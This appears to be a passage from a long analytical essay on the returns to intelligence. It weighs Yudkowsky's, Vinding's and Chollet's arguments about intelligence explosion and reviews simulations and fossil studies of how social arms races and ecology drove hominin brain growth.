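In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues that greater intelligence still brought substantial advantages long after hominins had surpassed chimpanzees. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation improved the wiring so that a brain could do the same work on 19%, and additional thinking were worth very little, the animal would do best to save the energy, and brains would shrink. Instead, hominin brains grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by his figures. Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made extra brain tissue more valuable, and that the benefits of additional thinking had not fallen sharply.

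In the earlier example of the hundred animals, successive steps of intelligence bring 10, 6 and 3 extra young. Suppose a fourth step brings none. Each unit of brain produces one step but also reduces the number of young by 4, so the species settles at two units. Then a mutation doubles the brain's efficiency, and each unit produces two steps. The first unit now brings 16 young, but a second brings only 3, fewer than the 4 it takes away, so the brain shrinks to one unit. If the third to sixth steps had brought 3 young each, the second and third units would have brought 6 each, and the brain would have grown to three units.

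However, this inference works only if brains grew because their wiring improved. With the original wiring, a richer diet that reduced the loss from each unit from 4 young to 2 would make the brain grow from two units to three, even if a fourth step brought nothing. Cleverer rivals could have the same effect by raising the benefits. Yudkowsky agrees that brain growth would be weaker evidence about what intelligence can do elsewhere if everyone tried to mate with whoever seemed even slightly smarter, because small differences in intelligence would then bring large differences in offspring.

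He also argues from the speed of change. By his figures, about 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, so the later step did not take ten times as long as the earlier one. He admits that these three fossils may not mark equal amounts of progress, but he thinks brain sizes, tools and campfires also suggest a steady or slightly accelerating pace.

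Yudkowsky uses a result from population genetics to answer the possible objection that improvements to the brain kept getting harder and stronger selection made up for it. In a population of size *N*, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to every member, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the probability is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03%, they are 0.06% and about 87,500 generations. If improvements to the brain had added so little, evolution would have slowed almost to a halt. This is a strong argument that they brought real gains in fitness, though it doesn't show whether those gains came from better tools, cheating companions or attracting mates.

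His argument from the lack of competitors is weaker. He notes that millions of species are poisonous and none dominates the "poison niche", so if returns to intelligence diminished strongly, we should see other species close behind humans. But humans did have a close competitor until the Neanderthals died out.

The most recent part of the record matters most for predicting the next step, and it gives the argument less support. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and some people today have unusually large heads even though their mothers survived giving birth to them. Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains as such in very recent evolution, and he thinks it plausible that the returns have levelled off. He also warns that better thinking doesn't always lead to more offspring. For example, John von Neumann, a mathematician reputed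 to be the smartest person who ever lived, had only one child.

### Gains that happen only once

Vinding argues that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from steps that can be taken only once, such as going from no language to language, or from no cumulative technology to some. Biologists can refine the theory of evolution, for example, but they can't discover it a second time.

Yudkowsky had considered a numerical version of a similar objection in 2013. Suppose that a society's power depends on the total amount of thinking its members share. A thousand people who share 1% of their thinking could outdo a hundred million who share none. But a thousand who shared all of it would still lose to a hundred million who shared 1%, because 1% of a hundred million is a million. In this model, nearly all the benefit comes from starting to share, which humans have already done.

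He replies that the printing press came long after speech and writing but seems to have brought larger gains than either. He is willing to believe that humans have crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way over them, rather than 10% or 0.03%. For instance, humans can't move onto new hardware or rewrite their own source code, and these abilities are reasonable guesses about where further thresholds might lie. But as he concedes, records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains, so the size of the next one remains a guess.

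Vinding also denies that a more intelligent machine would be as baffling to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans can think abstractly. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that even a computer built around a star would have to obey physics, so we can already calculate some of its limits.

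Yudkowsky's counterexample is an air conditioner. Somebody in 1517 who saw the design could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how temperature and pressure are related. Vinding is still right that humans could understand a good deal about a superior mind, but this would not help them much in a contest for power. A beginner who knows the rules of chess and understands what a grandmaster is trying to do will still lose.

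Vinding also uses chess as evidence that the human range of ability is wide and the room above it may be small. On the Elo scale, which predicts the results of games from the difference between two ratings, an early beginner is rated about 300. Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2882, and estimates put the best possible player at about 3600. The gap between the beginner and Carlsen is therefore more than three times the gap between Carlsen and the best possible player. But by Vinding's figure, a player who is 700 points behind can expect to score only about 1.5% of the available points. The best human could therefore be close to the top of the scale and still lose almost every game against the best possible player. Vinding grants that chess is a limited game, and in many other activities a slightly worse performance earns a slightly smaller reward.

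### One brain on its own

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, argued that a brain can do little by itself, and that a smart human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". He thought that most human intelligence resides in civilisation, in things like books, computers and science, so making one brain better would not make its owner proportionally more powerful. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

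Yudkowsky repeatedly asks whether Chollet's reasoning would also prove that humans can't greatly outdo chimpanzees. For example, when Chollet writes that a brain is one cog in a bigger process, Yudkowsky replies that the same is true of a chimpanzee, and that this did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. This is a good way to test a claim of impossibility, because a single real counterexample refutes it. The comparison proves that a large gap in ability can matter enormously, but it doesn't show how much power the next increase in intelligence would bring.

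Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world if intelligence were decisive. Yudkowsky answers that humans are too alike for this to be a fair test. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Selection could hardly build such an ability, so any complicated machinery in the brain has to be nearly universal among humans, and even Einstein had the same machinery as everyone else. Similarly, the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't. The argument is convincing, but if geniuses are too similar to everyone else to reveal the limits of a much greater mind, their achievements can't be used as evidence of its powers either.

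They also disagreed about children who grow up without human company. Chollet wrote that such children never develop human intelligence, and *How Smart Are Humans?*, another forum post, mentions them as a reason to doubt that humans are so much smarter than animals. Yudkowsky compared this to human eyesight. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly without light, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Human children have always had people around them, so there was no selection for a brain that could develop without them. He is right that the brain may still contribute a great deal. But Chollet's point holds in practice, because a human needs years of other people's help before becoming much of a threat to a chimpanzee.

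Yudkowsky's main example of a system that needed no such help is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. No human could reinvent centuries of Go strategy alone and then beat the masters, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days. Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because a program can play an enormous number of games quickly and every game has a clear result. In medicine or politics, a learner may have to wait years for the result of a single decision. Yudkowsky replies to such worries that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot. That is true, but the amount needed probably varies greatly between fields.

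He also cites a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human groups are bad at combining their brainpower, so a single mind can beat a group without matching its total brainpower. Kasparov played alone, but he had spent his life studying other players' games.

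## Simulated arms races in social cunning

Ancestral humans may have evolved bigger brains because thinking helped them find food and make tools, or because their rivals kept getting cleverer. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that a major cause of intelligence was the difficulty of living among clever members of one's own group. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named the idea in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), a book that reprinted Humphrey's essay alongside newer studies of primates. Like Humphrey's ratchet, the hypothesis predicts an arms race, because each gain in cunning raises the standard for everyone else.

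In *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, Byrne (2018) stresses that the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis covers friendship as well as deceit, since Machiavelli advised his prince to be kind and generous for as long as this was useful. Monkeys groom unrelated companions who later help them in fights. A young monkey who wants an adult's food may scream so that his high-ranking mother rushes over and drives the adult away. Byrne thinks a good memory and fast learning can explain most of this behaviour, without the ability to imagine what others are thinking. He no longer believes the hypothesis can fully explain why some animals are more intelligent than others.

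Several researchers have run simulations to try to find out whether such a race would start, how far it would go and whether anyone would be better off at the end, since verbal arguments can't settle these questions.

### Learned tricks and competition for mates

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates populations of about 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for mates by using learned strategies, or "memes". Genes control two features of the brain. Learning ability, *a*, runs from 0 to 1 and affects how quickly a male picks up memes. Capacity, *c*, determines how many he can hold, up to a maximum *c*ₘₐₓ of 16, 32 or 64. Both start at 0 in every individual.

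Each meme has a value and a complexity, and the more valuable memes tend to be more complex. Males invent memes at a low, constant rate, however good their brains are. Four rules do most of the work:

1. **Learning.** A male who already knows *n* memes picks up a new one at a rate proportional to (*a*/complexity) × *M* × exp[−(*n*/*c*)¹⁰], where *M* is the number of copies of that meme in the population. The last factor is close to 1 while he has room and close to 0 once he is full.
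2. **Contests.** A male's score, *m*, is the total value of the memes he knows. Male *i* beats male *j* with probability 1/(1 + exp[−0.5(*mᵢ* − *mⱼ*)]).
3. **Mating.** A male who wins a share *p* of his contests fathers the next child with a probability proportional to *f*ₘₐₓ × *p*^λ. Here *f*ₘₐₓ is the number of mates a male would have if he won every contest, and λ is set so that a male who wins half of them has one.
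4. **Survival.** A child reaches adulthood with probability exp{−½[(*a*/2)² + (*c*/2*c*ₘₐₓ)²]}, so a better brain makes an early death more likely.

For example, a male who scores 2 points more than each of his rivals wins 73% of his contests. If *f*ₘₐₓ is 10, he is about 3.5 times as likely to father the next child as a male who wins half.

Little changes at first, usually for between 5,000 and 25,000 generations. A male needs both the capacity to store memes and the ability to learn them. Having only one of these lowers his chance of surviving, and even a male with both gains nothing until he has learned something from someone else. This dormant phase tends to be shorter in larger populations, where more mutations occur.

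Once a few males are learning from each other, a "cognitive explosion" begins. Better brains keep more memes in circulation, and having more memes to learn makes a better brain more advantageous. Both features reach high levels within 5,000 to 10,000 generations. The memes get simpler because simple ones spread faster, so the population ends up with many fairly simple tricks.

Growth stops in the final phase, saturation. Gavrilets and Vose attribute this to large brains reducing survival. That is right for learning ability, which settles at an intermediate level where lower survival would cancel any further gain in mating. But they describe capacity as rising until it reaches the maximum the model allows. How much a given capacity reduces survival also depends on that maximum. With no learning ability, a child with room for 32 memes has an 88% chance of surviving if the maximum is 32, but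 97% if it is 64. The model therefore shows that a race could take off, but we can't use it to predict how large a brain the race would produce.

Gavrilets and Vose assumed both conditions in Humphrey's argument, that cleverness brings social success and that social success brings offspring. Weakening the second condition slows the race only a little. In one set of runs, cutting *f*ₘₐₓ from 20 to 5 lowered average capacity from 57.0 to 47.5 and average learning ability from 0.36 to 0.30. Gavrilets and Vose suggest that selection may now be reducing people's cognitive abilities, because social success no longer brings as many children. But they warn against applying the model directly to human history, and that warning surely applies to this suggestion too.

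### Who gains from the explosion

The explosion doesn't make individuals in the model better off on average. One male's win is another's loss, so the average male wins half his contests both before and after the explosion. Memes that both rivals know cancel out, and two males with scores of 20 and 18 have the same odds as two with 2 and 0. The males can't increase the total number of births either, because each female gives birth at a constant rate.

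But the brains lower everyone's chance of surviving to adulthood. When *c*ₘₐₓ was 64 and *f*ₘₐₓ was 10, average capacity reached 54.5 and average learning ability 0.33 in the same set of runs. Under the survival rule, about 10% of children with such a brain die before adulthood, whereas none did at the start. Births and deaths then balance at a population about 10% smaller. Females are worst off, since they inherit the brains and the added risk of early death, but only males use memes.

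This is the clearest case of an arms race whose gains are lost. At every step, a male with a slightly better brain than his rivals has more children, so selection favors better brains. His advantage disappears as his rivals catch up, but the drawbacks of a better brain remain. Gavrilets and Vose point out that a complex brain, once it exists, can also help with tools, language and the environment. That may well be true of real brains, but their simulation doesn't reward those uses.

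It is also doubtful that this is a race in cunning. No male in the model predicts what a rival will do, and a better brain only helps him copy and store tricks. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, argue that the model describes cultural learning, in which brains expand to absorb a growing stock of knowledge. They contrast this with a race in strategic thinking, which favours whoever can reason one step further than the others.

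They tested the two ideas on 280 Canadian children aged about three to seven. Each child watched an adult divide four stickers between two baskets and let a second adult choose a basket. The child then took the first adult's place for four rounds. The children mostly copied what they had seen, even though copying sometimes won them fewer stickers. Those who were better at working out what other people think copied fewer pointless actions, such as tapping each sticker, but were no better at exploiting their partner. This is decent evidence that young children copy before they scheme, but much weaker evidence about what selection favoured in their ancestors, because adults may use the same abilities differently.

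### Neural networks that pay for each neuron

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated individuals that play repeated games, and did not assume that a bigger brain brings success. Each individual has a small neural network, a set of connected nodes that pass numbers to one another. The network receives both players' payoffs from the previous round and outputs a probability of cooperating in the next. Between input and output, it can have up to 10 nodes for computation and 10 more for memory. A network with none of these nodes either always cooperates or always defects.

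McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of nodes in an individual's network. This measures how complicated the individual's behaviour could be, but a large network can still play badly.

In each generation, 50 networks all played one another. A network's fitness was its average payoff per round minus 0.01 for each node, and fitter networks left more offspring. Mutations added or removed nodes and changed the strength of connections. The researchers ran 10 simulations of 50,000 generations for each of two games. A player's payoffs per round were:

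| | Both cooperate | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| **Snowdrift game** | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would rather let the other dig, but digging alone is better than staying stuck. So some cooperation survives in equilibrium even in a single round, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

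If *k* of the 50 individuals cooperate, a cooperator earns 5 from each of the other *k* − 1 cooperators and 2 from each of the 50 − *k* defectors, or 3*k* + 95 in total. A defector earns 8 from each cooperator and 1 from each of the other 49 − *k* defectors, or 7*k* + 49 in total. The two totals are equal when *k* = 11.5, or 23% of the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding figure is zero.

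To find out when selection favoured larger networks, McNally and colleagues calculated the covariance between fitness and number of nodes in every generation. It is positive when larger networks tend to be fitter. For example, suppose half the networks have 2 nodes and a fitness of 3, and the other half have 4 nodes and a fitness of 5. The covariance is 1. Dividing it by the average fitness of 4 gives an expected increase of 0.25 nodes, so the average network size rises from 3 nodes to 3.25 in the next generation, before any mutations.

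Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was starting to rise above its single-round equilibrium. That point was near zero in the prisoner's dilemma and just above 23% in the snowdrift game. Andrew Jackson, one of the researchers, said that early cooperation "kicked off an evolutionary Machiavellian arms race" (Freiberger, 2012, *Does it pay to be clever?*).

Intermediate levels of cooperation matter because memory is only useful when opponents differ. If everyone always defects or everyone always cooperates, a network does best by always defecting, which requires no nodes. But when some opponents return cooperation and others don't, a network gains by telling them apart.

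Many of the evolved networks resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, or Pavlov, which repeats its own last move if the payoff was good enough. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks tended to be stronger when these strategies were more common (correlations of 0.20 and 0.24). In the prisoner's dilemma, this was true only when at least half of all moves were cooperative (0.55 and 0.32). Below that level, the correlations were slightly negative, and the pressure for larger networks came from stingier strategies that defected most of the time.

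Some networks learned to recognise constant defectors, while others cooperated at first and then defected. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) later used a simpler model to explain such behaviour. If animals cooperate only with those that seem cooperative, cheats benefit from hiding their cheating.

The arms race also tends to break down once discriminating networks have made cooperation common. Networks that always cooperate then do nearly as well in the games and avoid the fitness penalty for extra nodes, so they spread. Defectors spread in turn by exploiting them, cooperation collapses, and the cycle can begin again.

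In these games, unlike the contests for mates, everyone can gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 2 + 4*x*, where *x* is the share of moves that are cooperative. It therefore rises from 2 with no cooperation to 6 with full cooperation, while the penalty for a full set of 20 nodes is only 0.2.

On average, though, the populations did not get this gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, larger networks were associated with less cooperation (a correlation of −0.23), and in the snowdrift game there was practically no relationship (0.009). In the prisoner's dilemma, a fall of 10 percentage points in cooperation lowers each player's payoff by 0.4 a round, twice the penalty for having the largest possible network. Large networks did not necessarily cause the fall, because network size and cooperation both change over the cycle. Populations with larger networks also reached the highest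 levels of cooperation, so intelligence sometimes benefited everyone, but not reliably.

### Rival groups and free riders

Rivals can also come from outside the group. Ashton, Kennedy and Radford (2020) argue in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution* that researchers have neglected these outsiders, and call the intelligence needed to deal with them "Napoleonic". Intelligence seems more likely to benefit multiple individuals when groups compete with each other, since a whole group can share what its members win together.

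But sharing creates a free-rider problem. If everyone gets an equal share of the prize but bears the burden of their own effort, each member is tempted to let the others do the work. In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) modelled this problem for groups whose members can also evolve a better ability to work together. The group's performance depends on its members' average ability. In a group of eight, a member with a better brain bears the whole burden of it but raises the average by only an eighth of the improvement.

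Gavrilets writes collaborative ability as α. If *n* members each make an effort *x*, the group's strength is *n*^α × *x*. With eight members, strength is 2.8*x* when α is 0.5, 8*x* when α is 1 and about 12*x* when α is 1.2.

He compared two kinds of collective action. In "us versus nature" games, such as hunting or defence against predators, a group's success doesn't depend on what other groups do. If members start out making almost no effort, there is nothing to coordinate, and selection works against a higher α. Collaborative ability evolved in these games only when costs were low, benefits high and groups small, and when the animals already worked together fairly well.

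In "us versus them" games, groups fight over a fixed amount of resources. Some effort always evolves, because even a small effort gains a group a lot when its neighbours make none. When α is high enough for everyone to take part, each member's effort settles at (1 + *b*)/(*nc*), where *b* is the benefit at stake per member and *c* is now the cost of a unit of effort. If α is too low, roughly one member per group makes all the effort. Gavrilets notes that a few "impact hunters" and "impact patrollers" likewise provide most of the effort in chimpanzee groups.

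Fighting between groups favours greater collaborative ability, α, unless the fitness penalty for α, *s*, exceeds ln(*n*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is group size. Below that limit, α should evolve to 1/*s* − (*n* − 1)/ln(*n*). For a group of eight, the limit is about 0.30, so α should reach about 1.6 when *s* is 0.2 and should not evolve when *s* is 0.4. Gavrilets's simulations matched these predictions, producing high collaborative ability at 0.2 and low ability at 0.4. The limit is lower for larger groups because each member's brain makes less difference to the average.

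This race is also wasteful while the groups are only fighting each other. At an α of 1.6, a group of eight is about 30 times as strong as a single member, but every other group is equally strong, so the average group wins the same share of the same resources as before. Meanwhile, collaborative ability lowers each member's fitness by about 30% in the model, and the effort of fighting lowers it further. Because the group size is fixed, this loss never reduces the population.

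However, Gavrilets suggests that groups that have become good at collaborating in fights can still benefit by using the same ability to hunt or drive off predators, where a stronger group achieves more even if its neighbours are just as strong. He thinks this order is more plausible than collaborative hunting coming first, but says the idea still needs empirical support. It also depends on the skills carrying over from fighting to hunting, which he assumes in his model.

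### Tricksters, hunters and a fixed supply of food

*Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) extends Gavrilets and Vose's approach to vary the type of competition while keeping everything else the same. In their simulation, the environment supplies 3,000 units of food a year. "Trick" memes give an individual a larger share of the group's food, while "hunting" memes give the group a larger share of the total. Parents must spend two extra units of food on a child for each extra unit of memory.

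With only trick memes and a single group, brains grew, stopped growing and then shrank somewhat. Memory had no built-in maximum this time, so these runs better explain why growth ends. Learning takes time, and the average individual lived for about 27 years, so a larger memory stayed unfilled for more of its owner's life. Each further unit of memory therefore brought less benefit but the same disadvantage. Brains later shrank because smaller memes took over, which made a large memory even harder to fill. In another set of runs, doubling the lifespan raised the number of memes an average individual knew from about 16 to 36 and made the race much stronger.

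Trick memes produced smaller brains when the population was divided into competing groups, because tricks did nothing for the group and large-brained groups bred more slowly. Hunting memes, by contrast, produced large brains only when competition between groups was strong enough. When both kinds of meme were available, brains grew at every level of competition tested.

Markov and Markov conclude that a culture of tricks harms the group in the long run, because it enlarges brains and leaves parents able to raise fewer children. The hunting memes, which they describe as cooperative, don't increase the population's total food either. Even without memes, each individual can obtain up to 10 units of food, so a population of 450 could already collect 4,500 if the environment supplied that much. Better hunters therefore take food from other groups without adding to the total. If every group doubles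 its skill, each gets the same amount of food as before but needs more to support its larger brains.

The result could be different if better hunting brought in food that nobody had been able to reach, or if living in groups made some kinds of thinking unnecessary, a possibility these models leave out. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) points out that companions can reduce uncertainty as well as create it. For example, an animal that runs when its neighbours run doesn't have to spot a leopard itself. Where this effect is large enough, a more social life could favour a smaller brain.

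## The tripling of the hominin brain

Researchers built their simulations of social arms races to explain the growth of the hominin brain, which roughly tripled in size over the last four million years, from the australopiths, upright apes with small brains, to modern humans. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that australopiths had brains about twice as large as expected for their bodies, slightly larger than chimpanzees' brains. Modern humans have brains over five times as large as expected.

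Whether intelligence was an advantage depends partly on what caused this growth. If rivalry drove it, much of the gain may have cancelled out, as it did in the simulated contests for mates. If the difficulty of finding food drove it, greater intelligence could have left a hominin better off even when its neighbours were equally clever.

### Growth within species

Fossil skulls show roughly when brains grew. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) separated growth within each species from differences between species. They used the braincase volumes of 285 fossil hominins from about 20 species, covering seven million years. Because the dates, body weights and family tree are uncertain, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values.

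Within a species, later individuals tended to have larger brains for their bodies than earlier ones. Once the researchers accounted for this trend, differences in brain size between species were associated with body weight, not time. So brains seem to have grown gradually within species, rather than suddenly whenever a new species appeared. Growth was slow in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus* and faster in later ones such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports that growth accelerated.

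Puschel and colleagues conclude that no single constant pressure can explain the whole increase. We would expect acceleration from an arms race, but also if better tools made each further gain in intelligence more useful, or if a richer diet made brains easier to feed. We can't determine from the fossils which of these happened.

### Groups, predators and fruit

The best-known explanation is the social brain hypothesis, which the psychologist Robin Dunbar developed in the 1990s. Primates protect themselves from predators partly by living in groups, and these groups depend on personal relationships between their members. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs of animals and a group of 50 contains 1,225, so a member of a large group has far more relationships to keep track of. On this view, dangerous habitats favour larger groups, which in turn favour larger brains. The hypothesis overlaps with the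 Machiavellian one but emphasises holding a group together more than outwitting its members.

The main evidence for the social brain hypothesis is that primates in larger groups tend to have larger brains. But *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) found that fruit-eating predicted brain size better than group size did.

Fruit could matter in two ways. It is more scattered than leaves, so an animal with a better memory may find more of it. It also provides more accessible energy, which makes a brain of any size easier to feed but doesn't itself make intelligence more useful.

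In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) re-examined an older idea that bodies grow first and brains catch up later. Deaner and Nunn had found no such lag when they compared pairs of related primate species, but Dunbar found one using more recent estimates of when the species diverged. In many monkeys and apes, the brain then kept growing beyond the size expected for the body. Differences in relative brain size correlated with differences in group size (0.61) and, less strongly, in the share of fruit in the diet (0.42). Dunbar tested six possible causal orders, and the only statistically significant one was that larger groups led to larger brains, which led to larger bodies.

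Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Dunbar first found a modest correlation of 0.45 between relative brain size and time since divergence. He then sorted the pairs into clusters by their distance from a sloping line, fitted a separate line to each cluster, and got an average correlation of 0.93. But this sorting groups points that lie along the same slope, so the lines would fit well even if the clusters meant nothing. The link with group size doesn't depend on the clusters, but it rests on about 30 pairs of species, and a causal order inferred from correlations is always open to doubt.

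Dunbar applies the same account to hominins. Their relative brain size rose steeply from about 2.5 million years ago, when early *Homo* moved into more open country with more predators. About half a million years later, they began eating more meat. This timing fits the social brain hypothesis well enough, but it could also support the ecological explanation, because food is harder to find in open country.

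### Crowded fish and quarrelsome monkeys

Comparing close relatives removes some of the differences that confound comparisons across all primates. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compared two populations of a small fish that shelters in shells on the bed of Lake Tanganyika. Each fish had about six neighbours within half a metre where shells were plentiful, and about one where they were sparse. The crowded fish interacted about seven times as often. Among the 43 fish whose brains were measured, the crowded ones had brains about 17% larger at average body weight. Both populations fed equally often, so a better food supply is an unlikely explanation.

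This is good evidence that brain size can vary with social life, but it doesn't show that selection was responsible. Fish brains are plastic, so a fish that grows up in a crowd may simply develop a larger brain. The comparison also involves only two places, 14 kilometres apart, and any other difference between them could have affected brain size.

Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, measured social skills directly. Rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies and fight fiercely, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant. If competition were the main reason for social intelligence, the rhesus macaques should have done better, but the two species showed similar theory of mind.

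The researchers tested 60 rhesus and 40 Barbary macaques, all male. In one task, a monkey watched as a person saw fruit go into one of two boxes and then reached into one of them. The monkeys looked for about 4.0 seconds when the person reached into the wrong box and 2.9 seconds when she reached into the right one, as if they expected her to act on what she had seen. The two species did about equally well on this task and on two others, which tested whether they followed a person's gaze and understood her goals.

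The tolerant species did better on one measure, with 35% of Barbary macaques passing all three tasks compared with 12% of rhesus macaques. That measure is crude, because any score above zero counted as a pass and a monkey looking around at random would often pass. Still, the experiment gives no sign that fiercer competition produces better mind-readers. It does not settle whether group life itself favours intelligence, because the two species have similar group sizes and similar brain sizes.

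### The energy budget of a growing brain

None of these comparisons measures how much pressure it would take to produce a human brain of about 1.3 kg, rather than one just larger than a chimpanzee's. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to calculate this from the energy that brains use.

They modelled a population of females whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. A female's genes control how she divides her energy between these tissues at each age. Energy that goes into growing her brain can't go into growing the rest of her body or producing young.

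Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, a later version of the model, puts the figure at 313 megajoules per kilogram per year, compared with 30 for ordinary body tissue. A 1.3 kg brain uses about 407 megajoules a year, or roughly 270 kilocalories a day.

In return, the brain learns and remembers skills for obtaining energy. The model assumes that half the brain's energy goes into skills and that remembering one terabyte of skill takes 50 megajoules a year. An adult with a 1.3 kg brain, which uses 407 megajoules a year, can therefore maintain about 4 terabytes. More skill brings in more energy, which she can use for growth and reproduction.

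How much energy her skills bring in depends on what she uses them for. The model has four kinds of challenge, and evolution produces a different brain for each mixture of them:

| Challenge | Example | Effect on brain size of replacing ecological challenges with this one | Share in the best fit for *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ecological** | Foraging alone | — | 60% |
| **Cooperative** | Foraging with a partner | Smaller | 30% |
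| **Competition between individuals** | Outsmarting another female | Larger or smaller, depending on the returns to learning | About 0% |
| **Competition between groups** | Two females outsmarting another two | Usually smaller | 10% |

The returns to learning matter as much as the mixture. If returns diminish strongly, a young female's first few skills help her a great deal but later ones add little, so a large brain is a waste. Brains and bodies of human size evolved only when returns diminished weakly, so that she kept benefiting from new skills. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have this effect, because someone who has mastered the basics can go on learning from what others know.

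With the best-fitting mixture, the model produces an adult brain of 1.28 kg, but the researchers chose that mixture because it gave the right adult brain and body sizes. According to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 13 of the model's 26 parameters come from data, the modellers set eight by hand, and the remaining five, which describe the mixture and the returns to learning, were at least partly fitted to adult brain and body sizes. With this much freedom to adjust the model, it is not surprising that they could match two numbers. They also know of no data on how early humans divided their time, so the 60% is inferred from the model rather than observed.

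A better reason to take the model seriously is that it gives roughly the right lengths for childhood and adolescence, even though the researchers did not use those lengths to choose the mixture. But some of its evolutionary paths are implausible. On the way to *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, brain size swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

### Why cooperation shrank brains

Cooperation reduces brain size in the model because a female can use her partner's skills in place of her own. As a simplified example, suppose that one unit of skill brings in 10 units of energy, a second adds 6, a third adds 3 and a fourth adds 1, and that each unit of skill uses 4. A female foraging alone does best with two units of skill, which leave her with 16 − 8 = 8 units of energy.

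Now suppose she forages with a partner, their skills add together, and each gets the full return on the total. If her partner has one unit, she also does best with one, which gives her 16 − 4 = 12. A second unit would bring her only 3 more and use up 4. Both females end up with half as much skill as before and are better off. If her partner had two units, she would do best with none, and would get 16 while her partner got 8. González-Forero and Gardner describe this as cooperation inviting cheating.

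They cite naked mole rats, which are the most cooperative breeders among mole rats and have the smallest brains for their size. They acknowledge that mammals whose young receive care from adults other than the mother tend to have larger brains, but argue that this is a different kind of cooperation because it helps the young and stops in adulthood.

Competition between individuals fails as an explanation for another reason. A cleverer rival leaves a female with too little energy to grow a full-sized body. When returns to learning diminish weakly, competition enlarges the brain, but females end up with larger brains and smaller bodies than modern humans have. If competition is more frequent, growing a brain may stop being worthwhile, and females put their energy into breeding early.

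Competition between groups can start an arms race when there is also a good deal of cooperation. In these races, brain size rose and fell in cycles or collapsed instead of settling at a large value, because energy became so hard to win from large-brained opponents that growing a larger brain was no longer worthwhile. By contrast, arms races in the simulations of learned tricks and contests for mates led to lasting increases in brain capacity. The main difference is that in González-Forero and Gardner's model, each female has to fuel her brain with the energy she obtains by using it.

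### Where ecology ends and social life begins

Supporters of the social brain hypothesis object to treating ecology and social life as rival explanations. Dunbar agrees that ecological problems such as predators create the need for large groups, but he argues that primates solve these problems socially and need large brains to keep large groups together. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask what share of brain growth was ecological, because the ecological problems favored larger brains by making group life necessary.

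The energy model can't really test this argument. Every female in it has the same chance of surviving at each age, so joining a larger group can't make anyone safer. Its social challenges involve cooperating or competing over energy with one partner or a few opponents of the same age. It doesn't include friendships or reputations. Females reproduce by cloning, so there are no males and no competition for mates, which drove the arms race in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation. The near-zero share for competition between individuals therefore applies only to contests over food and doesn't rule out social competition in general.

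Part of the 60% may also reflect social life. A woman who digs up roots by herself faces an ecological challenge, but if her mother taught her which roots to dig for, the skill is social. The model produces a human-sized brain only when returns to learning diminish weakly, and the most plausible source of those returns is other people's knowledge. Still, the model shows that a purely ecological benefit can in principle be large enough for a human-sized brain to evolve.

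### A brain that grows as a by-product

González-Forero modeled the whole path of evolution, whereas the 2018 version by González-Forero and Gardner had calculated only the endpoint. He let females with australopith-sized brains evolve, then gave them the human mixture of challenges and weakly diminishing returns to learning. Adult brain size rose from about 0.6 kg to about 1.3 kg.

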